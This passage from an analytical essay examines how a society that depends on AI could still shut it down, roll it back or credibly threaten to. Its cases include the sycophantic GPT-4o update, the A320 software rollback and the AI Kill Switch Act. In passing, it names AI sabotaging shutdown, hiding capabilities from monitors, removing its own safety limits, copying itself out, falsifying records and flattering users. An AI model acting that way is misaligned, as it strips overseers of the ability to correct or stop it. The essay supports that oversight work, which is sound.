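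Dividing a shutdown by use means stopping a model from handling payments, for example, while it keeps dispatching electricity. The developer can do this only if it knows what its customers use the model for. Otherwise, the customers must make the change themselves.

An operator can also leave an AI running but take away some of its permissions. A payments AI that may no longer release money can still check transactions and leave the decision to a clerk, if the bank still has clerks who can judge them. An AI without internet access cannot easily copy itself elsewhere, but a hospital scheduler that needs only the hospital's records could still work much as before. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, so that they can revoke its access separately. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular,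 another security company, recommends credentials that expire. The agent then stops unless someone renews them, so putting off a shutdown decision no longer keeps the AI running by default. But an organisation that depended on its agents would be tempted to renew the credentials automatically.

Limits on speed or volume keep every service running, but at a lower rate. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. Agents built on the model become much more useful, but soon some are helping to destabilise a small country's government and others are stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. It also contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss switching to fallback systems. Several months later, after identifying the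 culprits, it lifts the limit.

The exemption for energy firms makes sense in that story because the danger comes from other people misusing the model. If the model itself were misaligned, the exemption would have the same drawback as the Pentagon's waiver for mission-critical uses of Claude. A limit also helps only against harm that takes many steps, such as breaking into thousands of computers, since a slow AI can still give one disastrous instruction. And some services can't run slowly. For example, a grid AI would be useless if it made its decisions an hour late.

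Finally, a government could shut down an AI by region, stopping the grid AI in one province while it keeps running in the others. This suits a country with few dispatchers left who can run the grid by hand, because they might manage one province but not all of them. A regional shutdown would be less effective against a payments AI, which can move money in one city from a server in another.

### How a partial shutdown changes the decision

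In the example country, stopping only the payments AI does a harm of 6. Suppose it also has a 50% chance of removing the danger. Perhaps the fault arose when engineers adapted the model for banks, in which case only the payments AI has it, or perhaps it arose in the training that the models in all four services share, and investigators think the two equally likely. If the losses do not add together, the expected harm of stopping the payments AI is

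0.5p × 100 + (1 − 0.5p) × 6 = 6 + 47p

Carrying on has an expected harm of 100p, and stopping payments has an expected harm of 6 + 47p, so stopping payments is better once p exceeds 6/53, or about 11%. A full shutdown that is certain to work causes a harm of 40, so it is better than stopping payments only when p exceeds 34/47, or about 72%. When a full shutdown was the only alternative to carrying on, its threshold was 40%.

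The partial option therefore makes the government more likely to act but less likely to shut down the whole AI. If p is 20%, a government without this option would keep the AI running and accept an expected harm of 20. With the option, it stops only payments and reduces the expected harm to 15.4. If p is 50%, the government would otherwise stop everything and accept a harm of 40. It now stops only payments, which reduces the expected harm to 29.5.

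At 50%, the partial shutdown is better on average, but it leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe, while a full shutdown leaves none. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction may therefore prefer the full shutdown. If the catastrophe counts as 1,000 instead of 100, stopping payments becomes worthwhile at about 1%, and a full shutdown becomes better at about 7%.

Being able to shut down part of the AI restores only about a sixth of the protection lost to dependence. Dependence had reduced the value of the shutdown option from 7.5 units to 2, given a 5% chance of a strong warning (p = 0.8) and a 20% chance of a weak one (p = 0.2). With the partial option, the government can respond to a weak warning by stopping payments. This saves 4.6 units when the warning comes, or 0.9 on average. A strong warning still calls for a full shutdown, so the total value rises to about 2.9.

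These results depend heavily on the 50% chance that stopping payments removes the danger.

| Chance that stopping payments removes the danger | Stop payments once p exceeds | Stop everything once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 40% |
| 25% | 20% | 48% |
| 50% | 11% | 72% |
| 75% | 8% | Never |

If the chance is only 10%, the partial option is nearly useless, because it is the best choice only between 39% and 40%. A full shutdown is never the best choice once the chance is above about 64%, even for a government certain that a catastrophe is coming.

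A government could also stop payments first and the other services later. If it could tell in time whether the first step had worked, it would shut down the other services only if that step had failed. The expected harm would then be 6 + 17p, which is less than that of an immediate full shutdown at any p. Stopping payments would be worthwhile if p were above about 7%. But it would be hard to tell whether the first step had worked, because a quiet month could mean either that the danger has gone or that the AI has not yet done anything visible.

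### When the same fault is everywhere

If all four services use the same model, a fault in one is probably a fault in all. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated between copies of one model. In a simulated market, ten copies together had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. This is because their errors had an average correlation, ρ, of about 0.68, and by the standard formula, n forecasters are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies of a payments AI monitoring one another would be a similarly poor safeguard.

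Buying from several companies can help less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

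When one Google model and one Writer model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A bank that kept one as a backup for the other might have had almost no backup, and no way to tell from the labels.

Similar results come from other kinds of work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

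*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These are high, but correlation is a poor measure here. Two forecasters who had never met and who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would make them both wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

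The choice of comparison affects the other studies too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of how alike models are can change drastically depending on the definition of independence and the models and questions chosen. A multiple-choice question may have one tempting wrong answer that unrelated people would also pick, so 33% may be too low a baseline. The answer key may also contain mistakes, so two good models could both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

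None of these experiments measured misalignment, and two models can misremember the same fact without sharing an unintended goal. Still, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that models resemble each other because developers use overlapping data, similar designs and similar training on human feedback, and unintended goals could spread across companies in the same ways. A rival's model therefore isn't necessarily safe just because another company made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends testing how models behave relative to one another instead of counting their providers. A government could run these tests before it needed a replacement.

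### Other ways a partial shutdown can fail

The services may be hard to separate. Stopping the payments AI causes a harm of only 6 if hauliers can still get paid and power stations can still buy fuel. If the freight AI will not release a lorry until the payments AI confirms payment, both services stop and the harm is greater. Danger can also spread through these connections, since an agent in the payments system that has given instructions to agents in the freight system may have done its damage before anyone disconnects it.

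Officials may also be unable to identify the dangerous part. If they know that one of the four AIs is misaligned but not which one, stopping payments has a 25% chance of removing the danger, and the threshold for doing it rises from 11% to 20%. Guccione, in McEachran's article, advises organisations to keep an inventory of the models in their important processes and the systems connected to them. That would help investigators trace a known fault, but not find an unnoticed one. Marlin, a critic quoted by Computer Weekly, calls detection "the real bottleneck".

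Even after a successful partial shutdown, other AI may take over the work. A bank that loses its payments AI on Monday still has thousands of payments to make on Tuesday, and its staff may ask a general-purpose assistant to make them. If the assistant has the same fault, the shutdown will have disrupted the bank without removing the danger. OpenAI moved much of its computing power to other models when it restricted its Astra models in August 2026. It had good reasons to, but a bank under pressure might switch systems without checking whether the substitute was safer. Whoever orders the payments AI stopped would therefore also have to specify which other systems may do its work.

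### The AI Kill Switch Act

Others later fitted O'Brien and colleagues' plan into wider schemes. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treated restrictions on deployed models as one of several layers of defence, and called for continuous monitoring and for thresholds for when to apply the restrictions. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published an incident response system for organisations that depend on AI for their operations. Chinese authorities are extending their national emergency framework to advanced AI, although *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that they were still developing concrete measures for prevention and warning.

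These plans are weakest on when to switch a model back on. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found mostly the phrase "reduced to an acceptable level" instead of a firm standard. The main exception was for protecting a model's weights from theft. Without a standard, officials cannot say how long a partial shutdown will last, so the disruption is harder to estimate and they may be slower to order a shutdown.

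The idea of graded restrictions has reached the U.S. Congress. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and to companies that offer such models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down.

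The bill also describes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which echoes the term O'Brien and colleagues used. Its measures include slowing a model, reducing its computing power, disabling a capability, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill's sponsors announced that it would "establish" a graduated framework (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but under the bill's text, the Secretary would only have to consider requiring one.

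The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would count:

- An AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- An AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
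- An AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- An AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only one of these requires deaths or damage, so the Secretary could act on a warning well before a catastrophe. But none of them counts if it happens in structured testing. The sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would cover such an incident, since the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

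An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to warn users how the order might affect them and preserve the model's weights, which would allow a restart after a false alarm. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also appeal to a federal court.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, $20 million is more than two weeks' income. A company that earned $10 billion a year would take in about $27 million a day, so it could keep the model running, pay the maximum fine and still have money left over. The rest of the pressure to comply would have to come from concern for its reputation and the threat of a court order.

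Other bills in Congress would give the power to shut down AI to different people. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies. Senator Rand Paul objected when Kennedy tried to fast-track it on 16 September. Paul said AI would be "throughout the economy" and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The revenue test in the House bill would exempt most makers of such software, but their products could still fail if the government stopped the underlying model. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what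 regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. That wording covers future harm, whereas an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already happened.

On 26 November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control and where Lieu will be part of the party's leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, co-chairs a new caucus on AI safety. The law firm Crowell & Moring also notes support for kill switches in both parties, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And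 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

California came closer to having such a law. The state legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recounts. The bill's clause on disruption to critical infrastructure applied when a developer was carrying out a full shutdown, which is too late to train a grid dispatcher. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider the same risk while writing the rules, when there is still time to require a backup. The Act's provisions on emergency orders do not mention infrastructure, so a Secretary deciding whether to stop the example country's grid AI would be guided only by the general duty to act proportionately.

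## Can a society go back to an earlier version of the AI?

A government that can't do without its AI, and can't tell which part of it is dangerous, might still be able to replace it with the version it used last year. This is called a rollback, and it is one of the graded measures in the AI Kill Switch Act. A rollback should do much less harm than a shutdown because, if it works, a hospital still has a scheduler the next morning, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

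### What a rollback involves

A society can go back to an earlier model only if someone has kept it, and the model's weights alone are not enough. The model also relies on written instructions, filters and connections to databases and other programs, which engineers change as the model changes. If a hospital has since changed how it stores patient records, last year's scheduling model may be unable to read them.

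The operator must then redirect users to the old version. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this by itself if it has enough computers ready. If customers run their own copies, each one has to switch.

Engineers also have to check that connected systems still work. The freight AI might send the payments AI messages in a format that only the newer version understands. Someone also has to find out what the newer version did while it was running and repair any damage. This could take far longer than replacing the AI.

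### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

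ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to install anything, because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. OpenAI still had the previous version, and the update had been out for only three days.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it had liked it. Within days, after seeing how the model behaved with the public, the company decided to go back to the earlier version. Millions of people can notice flattery in their own conversations, but if a model hid what it was doing, its developer might not see a reason to go back.

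### The return to older software on the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising near Tampa when its nose dropped for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident investigation agency BEA. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that the aircraft lost only 100 feet, but 22 people were injured.

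Airbus suspected L104, a recent version of the software in a computer that helps steer the aircraft. The safety engineering newsletter SCSC (2026) explains that a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory, and that Airbus found L104 vulnerable to such errors. In the worst case, the computer could move the control surfaces violently enough to break the aircraft.

On 28 November Airbus sent airlines an alert, *ATA 27* (2025), telling them to return to the previous software version, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight. Airbus expected the work to take three hours per aircraft. Mechanics could load the old software through a cable on most of the aircraft, but had to replace the computers on others. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the roughly 11,300 A320-family jets that CTV News counts in service. Airbus (2025) announced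 that fewer than 100 still needed the work by 1 December.

The airlines could move this fast because they already had mechanics who knew the aircraft and an older version that Airbus considered free of the fault. The FAA, the American regulator, estimated the labour cost at $255 per aircraft in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), but that excludes replacement parts and cancelled flights. EasyJet and Wizz Air finished without cancelling any flights, according to Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update* (2025). The Colombian airline Avianca, with over 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel before 9 December.

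Daily Sabah also reports that the work took longer because Airbus didn't have an up-to-date record of which aircraft used which version, and its alert gave no serial numbers, so airlines had to find the affected jets themselves. At least one large airline also had too few of the devices that load the software.

Airbus ordered all this when the link between L104 and the JetBlue incident was still "possible but unproven". It had older software ready, whereas Boeing had to rewrite its software after the first 737 MAX crash. When going back takes a few hours, even fairly weak evidence justifies it. Airbus may also have acted quickly because it had seen hesitation damage Boeing's reputation.

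### The previous version may have the same fault

Airbus could tell airlines that the versions before L104 were unaffected. OpenAI had less basis for saying this about the earlier version of GPT-4o, because its checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the concern was older than the update. OpenAI called the previous version "more balanced", but it could still have been somewhat sycophantic.

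A hidden fault could go back much further. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and each involved new post-training, the stage that shapes how an already trained model behaves. If a model had picked up an unintended goal before that stage, all of its updates might share it. In that case, going back one version or even five would not remove the goal.

Suppose investigators in the example country put the chance that the previous version shares the fault at 60%. Rollback would then remove the danger at most 40% of the time. If rollback caused no harm itself, the government should do it, because it would reduce the expected harm from 100p to 60p. But if p were above about 67%, a full shutdown would be better than rollback, even though the shutdown itself would cause a harm of 40.

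Going further back may help, since an older version is less likely to share the fault. It is also likely to do the work less well. Let f be the chance that a version shares the fault and r the harm done by returning to it. If the losses do not add together, the expected harm is

100fp + r(1 − fp)

The table uses invented figures for three old versions.

| Choice | Harm of the change | Chance that the fault remains | Expected harm if p = 20% | If p = 50% | If p = 80% |
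|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100% | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Previous version | 3 | 60% | 14.6 | 32.1 | 49.6 |
| Two-year-old version | 10 | 30% | 15.4 | 23.5 | 31.6 |
| Five-year-old version | 25 | 5% | 25.8 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| Full shutdown | 40 | 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The more worried the government is, the further back it should go. With these figures it would never choose a full shutdown, because even if catastrophe were certain, the five-year-old version would leave an expected harm of less than 29. If strong and weak warnings are as likely as before, having all three old versions raises the value of being able to intervene from 2 units to about 3.7, compared with 2.9 when the government could stop only the payments AI. But this assumes that a five-year-old model still runs, and that hospitals and banks can still work with it.

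### Users and connected systems adapt

OpenAI reversed its update before anyone had time to build much on it. A model is harder to withdraw after people have used it for a year. When OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o altogether, users made the company bring it back.

Airlines had longer to get used to L104, which Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) already offered. Pilots can come to rely on features that an older version lacks. Airbus had warned about this in its safety magazine when discussing computers whose software predated an improvement to landings. It compared a pilot who counts on the missing improvement to a driver who wrongly thinks the car has anti-lock brakes.

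So the airlines had to change their documents as well as their software. Airbus's parts catalogue restricted which components mechanics could interchange, and Airbus told them to disregard some of those restrictions until it could revise them. More than seven months after the alert, the European regulator, EASA, was still clarifying how airlines had to amend their flight manuals in its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026).

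AI could make rollback much harder, because people tend to give a more capable version more to do. Suppose the hospital's new scheduler also orders blood and medicines, which the old one never did. After a month, the purchasing staff can take the ordering back. After three years those staff have left, so for ordering, a rollback does as much harm as a shutdown. The harm from a rollback can therefore grow for the same reason that the harm from a full shutdown rose from 2 to 40, and the increase can be just as hard to notice.

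### What the newer version leaves behind

An airline could replace L104 without undoing past flights, but replacing an AI that handles money and records may also require undoing some of what it did. According to a commentary in Gulf News, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, and does not correct customer records it has already changed. The same is true if an older agent takes its place.

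The old version would also have to work from the data the newer one had left behind. If a misaligned freight AI had been falsifying delivery times, its honest predecessor would plan next week's routes from false figures. Going back to the old version also wouldn't stop programs the newer one had written or affect any copies it had made of itself elsewhere.

Restoring old data along with the old model would fix some of this, but it would also remove valid records. If the country's banks went back to last month's records, they would erase a month of genuine wage and rent payments along with the fraudulent ones. Someone would have to go through the transactions and decide which to keep. If staff could no longer do that without an AI, they would need one they trusted, and the old version might be the only candidate.

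Some effects can't be reversed. Someone who resigned because GPT-4o encouraged them to would not have got their job back when OpenAI restored the previous version.

### When the old version is not good enough

Airbus' alert lists L104 as part of a programme that, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), helps to reduce major risks such as loss of control in flight. Airlines that returned to L103+ therefore gave up some protection against one danger to avoid another. That was probably an easy choice, since the older software had been good enough to fly with. EASA now also lets airlines install later versions without the fault, so they needn't stay on L103+.

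An earlier version could do the job less well. The five-year-old grid AI may never have dealt with the wind farms that now supply a third of the country's power. An old payments AI would face criminals who still had new models, and it would lack defences against tricks discovered since its release. If the feared catastrophe was a cyberattack by another AI, going back could make it more likely.

This matters most for the oldest versions, which are most likely to be free of the fault. A government could use an old model for the simpler work and let people handle the rest, or use it only until engineers built a safe replacement. Either plan is easier if the government knows beforehand what the old model can no longer do.

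### Keeping a way back

A developer that wants to be able to go back should store the weights, instructions, filters and connecting software for several versions, including at least one old enough to predate a fault that nobody has noticed yet. It also needs computers that can run them. Storage costs little, but keeping computers free for a model that nobody is using is expensive, and a company will be tempted to use them for something else.

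To go back to an earlier version, the AI's customers need an up-to-date list of which version runs where, a list Airbus lacked, and enough people and equipment to change every copy at once. They also need separate records of what each version did, stored where the AI can't alter them. Without those records, nobody can tell the fraudulent payments from the genuine ones.

One way to keep an old version usable is to let some people keep using it. In 2026 U.S. airlines avoided newer versions of the 737 MAX's flight management software because of bugs (Ostrower, 2026, *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*). Boeing then went back to older software on new aircraft so that it could keep delivering them (Aviation Week, 2026, *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*). The airlines' reluctance presumably helped, since crews were still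 flying with the older versions every day. In the example country, one region could likewise stay a version behind the rest.

To practise going back to an earlier version, a hospital could run last year's version of its AI scheduler for one real Saturday every few months. That would show whether the old version can still read the records and which jobs it no longer covers, and the hospital could then keep a person in practice at each of those jobs. A successful trial would not show whether the old scheduler was misaligned. To find that out, the developer would have to run each new test for misalignment on all the versions it had stored. If they all failed, the government would know before an emergency that it had no safe version to go back to.

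## When is a threat to shut AI down believed?

The third reply to the argument about hollow options is that the threat of a shutdown can protect people even if nobody ever turns off the hospitals' AI, much as the threat of a strike can raise wages. But an employer who knows that the union can't afford a long strike may refuse to pay more. A threat to shut down AI may fail for a similar reason, because anyone can see how much a country depends on it.

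### Whom the threat addresses

A government could direct the threat at an AI's developer, the organisations that use it, another country or the AI itself. Developers are probably the easiest to deter, because they lose income when their model is shut down and can act to prevent a shutdown even if nothing would deter the AI.

Some people are already trying to pressure AI developers through the courts. On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to make them halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The following week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A judge could order a halt to development without closing hospitals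 that depend on existing models, because those models would keep running.

The threat may also affect customers. A bank that expects to lose its AI at short notice has a reason to keep its old software working. Doing so lowers C, which makes a shutdown more likely and gives other banks the same reason to prepare. If banks instead assume that no government would dare to shut the AI down, they dismiss their clerks, which raises C and makes the assumption correct.

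Financial incentives can lead a company to run tests it would otherwise skip, but no company can find a hidden goal that nobody knows how to detect. A company that will lose its product if it finds a fault also has a reason not to look for one, or to keep quiet about what it finds. According to CalMatters, experts advising California's governor recommended that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and that whistleblower protections cover contractors and former employees. Such rules would make it riskier to hide a fault, but a company could still avoid looking for one.

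### Working backwards from the last move

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat usually commits someone to an act they would rather not carry out, so they have to give the other side a reason to believe it. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a test that game theorists now call subgame perfection. An analyst starts with the last decision in a game, works out what the person making it would prefer at that point, and rules out any plan that depends on their doing something else. By this test, a threat is credible if the threatener would still want to carry it out when the time came.

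Suppose the developer of the example country's payments AI can save $50 million by skipping safety tests. If it skips them, the AI misbehaves and the government finds out. If the government tolerates the misbehaviour, the country suffers a harm of 10, perhaps because there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assume for now that either a full shutdown or stopping only payments would end the danger.

| Government's response | Harm to the country | Loss to the developer |
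|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the misbehaviour | 10 | None |
| Shut everything down | 40 | $2 billion |
| Stop only payments | 6 | $200 million |

If the government can only shut everything down, it tolerates the misbehaviour, because a shutdown would do more harm (40) than the misbehaviour does (10). The developer foresees this and skips the tests. Angry speeches by ministers beforehand don't change either number. If the government can stop only payments, the harm from stopping them falls to 6, and it would go ahead. Skipping the tests would then save the developer $50 million but lose it $200 million, so it runs them, and the government never has to stop anything.

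The threat to stop payments works only if the government is likely enough to notice skipped tests. Skipping them saves the developer $50 million and getting caught would cost it $200 million, so it will skip them if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 25%. The Indian Express (2026) lists the need for constant monitoring among the objections to AI kill switches, and the threat to stop payments is limited by the same need.

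For the threat to be believed, the government must also expect the partial shutdown to work, and it may not if it is unsure which part of the AI is faulty. If stopping payments had only a 50% chance of removing the danger, the expected harm would be 10.7, slightly more than the harm of doing nothing. The developer would know that the government would back down, so it would not believe the threat.

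A threat of full shutdown is sometimes credible. The government would carry it out if tolerating the misbehaviour did a harm of more than 40, so it could deter a developer from anything that dangerous, provided that people would see the danger in time. The developer may also be unsure of the government's figures. With $2 billion at stake, even a 2.5% chance of a full shutdown is enough to make skipping the tests not worth the risk, so a company may take precautions even if it thinks the government would almost certainly not carry out the threat.

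Selten himself doubted that people follow backward reasoning to its conclusion. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), he imagined a chain with shops in twenty towns that faces a new competitor in each, one town at a time. A price war always costs the chain more than sharing the market. In the last town, it has no later competitor to deter, so it should share. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, so the chain should never fight. Selten admitted that in the chain's position he would fight early on to deter later competitors.

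A government that deals with many developers might do the same. A full shutdown does 30 more units of harm than tolerating one case of misbehaviour, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented more than three later cases. Stopping something small might earn the same reputation with less harm.

### Sanctions a regulator would use

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator has trouble making its threats believable if its only sanction is drastic. A broadcasting authority that can only take a television station off the air will not do so over a modest breach, because viewers and politicians would be furious, and the station knows this. They recommended a pyramid of sanctions, in which the regulator begins with persuasion and warnings, then moves up through fines and prosecution to suspending and finally revoking a licence. They kept the drastic sanction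 at the top because companies are more willing to accept a fine if refusing would lead to something worse.

For AI, the lower levels might include outside inspections, fines, tighter limits on requests and bans on particular uses. These smaller sanctions would also help against misbehaviour that grows in small steps. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described a child who is told not to go in the water and sits on the bank with his feet in it. If his parents let that pass, he stands up, then wades, and soon he is swimming. A developer could extend an AI's permissions a little each month, and no single extension would justify a harm of 40. A government with small sanctions could respond to the first extension.

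But starting at the bottom of the pyramid takes time. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky objected in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that a nuclear plant might explode before the regulator learned how far up it needed to go. A government with strong evidence against an AI would need to be able to skip the warnings.

### Leaving something to chance

During the Cold War, few people believed that the United States would deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A country that would never choose such a war can take a smaller step that might lead to it, such as sending troops to a place where fighting could get out of hand. The other side then has to fear that war could start by accident.

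Suppose the example country cannot cleanly stop payments for long, but can suspend the payments AI for a day while engineers repair it. This does a harm of 2 and costs the developer only $10 million, too little to deter it. But there is some chance, *e*, that the suspension will set off other failures. Hauliers might go unpaid, fuel might not reach the power stations, and the country might end up with everything shut down. The government's expected harm from the suspension is

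2(1 − *e*) + 40*e* = 2 + 38*e*

This is below 10, the harm of tolerating the misbehaviour, as long as *e* is below about 21%. The developer's expected loss exceeds the $50 million it would save by skipping its tests once *e* is above about 2%. Between those figures, the government would be willing to suspend the AI, and the developer would rather run its tests than risk suspension. If *e* is 10%, for example, the government accepts an expected harm of 5.8, while the developer expects to lose about $209 million.

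This threat is believable because the danger is real, which is also the main objection to it. A government that took a 10% risk of full shutdown ten times would have about a 65% chance of suffering at least one. The developer also has to think that officials could not stop the failures from spreading. Officials ought to be learning how to stop them, and it would be perverse to leave hospitals and power stations badly protected to keep the threat believable.

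### Lowering the cost first

Schelling also studied commitment devices, arrangements made in advance that make it harder to back out of a threat or promise. A general who burns the bridge behind his army cannot retreat, so the enemy has more reason to believe he will fight. A government that threatens to shut down an AI could instead make the shutdown less harmful, so it would have less reason to back down.

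It could do this by buying AI from several suppliers and regularly testing backups. In the payments game, a full shutdown becomes a credible threat once C falls below 10. Reducing C from 40 to 15 would save 25 if a shutdown happened, but it would deter only misbehaviour more serious than skipping tests, because 15 is still more than 10. The developer must also know about the backups, because a secret backup would keep a hospital open but would not deter anyone.

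Making the threat credible is expensive. Suppose that without it the developer would misbehave one year in five, and that deterring this would save 2 units a year on average. The country should not spend more than that on deterrence alone, though backups could justify more because they would also help in a cyberattack or a power failure. Buying from several suppliers could waste money if their models shared the same fault.

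### Automatic triggers

A threat to shut down an AI is more believable if the shutdown is automatic, because it doesn't depend on a minister keeping her nerve. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and did so four times in March 2020. Traders tolerate these halts because they are short, even when the panic turns out to be unjustified.

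An automatic rule lasts only as long as people decide to keep it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the markets shut, which made prices fall faster. The rule closed the markets twice in four trading days, and the regulator suspended it that same week.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem for a full AI shutdown. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of misbehaviour that would end in catastrophe, and that the trigger catches 90% of these cases but also goes off by mistake in 5% of the other years. About 85% of its alarms would be false. With C at 40, false alarms would cause an average harm of about 2 a year, while catching the real cases would avert at most 0.9. With C at 2, false alarms would cause an average harm of only about 0.1 a year. An automatic full shutdown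 therefore suits a country that hardly depends on its AI, but such a country also least needs help making its threat credible.

A developer could learn what limit would trigger a shutdown and stay just inside it. Keeping the limit secret would make this harder, but then the developer would not know what to avoid.

### An independent authority

The government could give the switch to someone who cares less about the disruption. An official who gave the disruption a fifth of its true weight would count a full shutdown's harm of 40 as only 8. She would shut the AI down rather than tolerate misbehaviour that did a harm of 10, so developers would believe her threat. But if one of them misbehaved anyway, perhaps by accident, she would do the country a harm of 40 to prevent a harm of 10.

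She might also use the switch for political ends, which would be unjust and would weaken the threat. Schelling observed that a gunman who says he will shoot if you take another step must also convince you that he won't shoot if you stop. A company that expected the authorities to punish it for its political opinions would gain little protection from testing its models. Anthropic has some reason to worry, since a federal court found that one of the Pentagon's measures against it was retaliation.

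Judges are harder for a governor to pressure. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. The company might also benefit from the delay while a court considered the case.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI once had something close to an independent authority. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but five days later OpenAI announced that he would return, and three of the four left the board.

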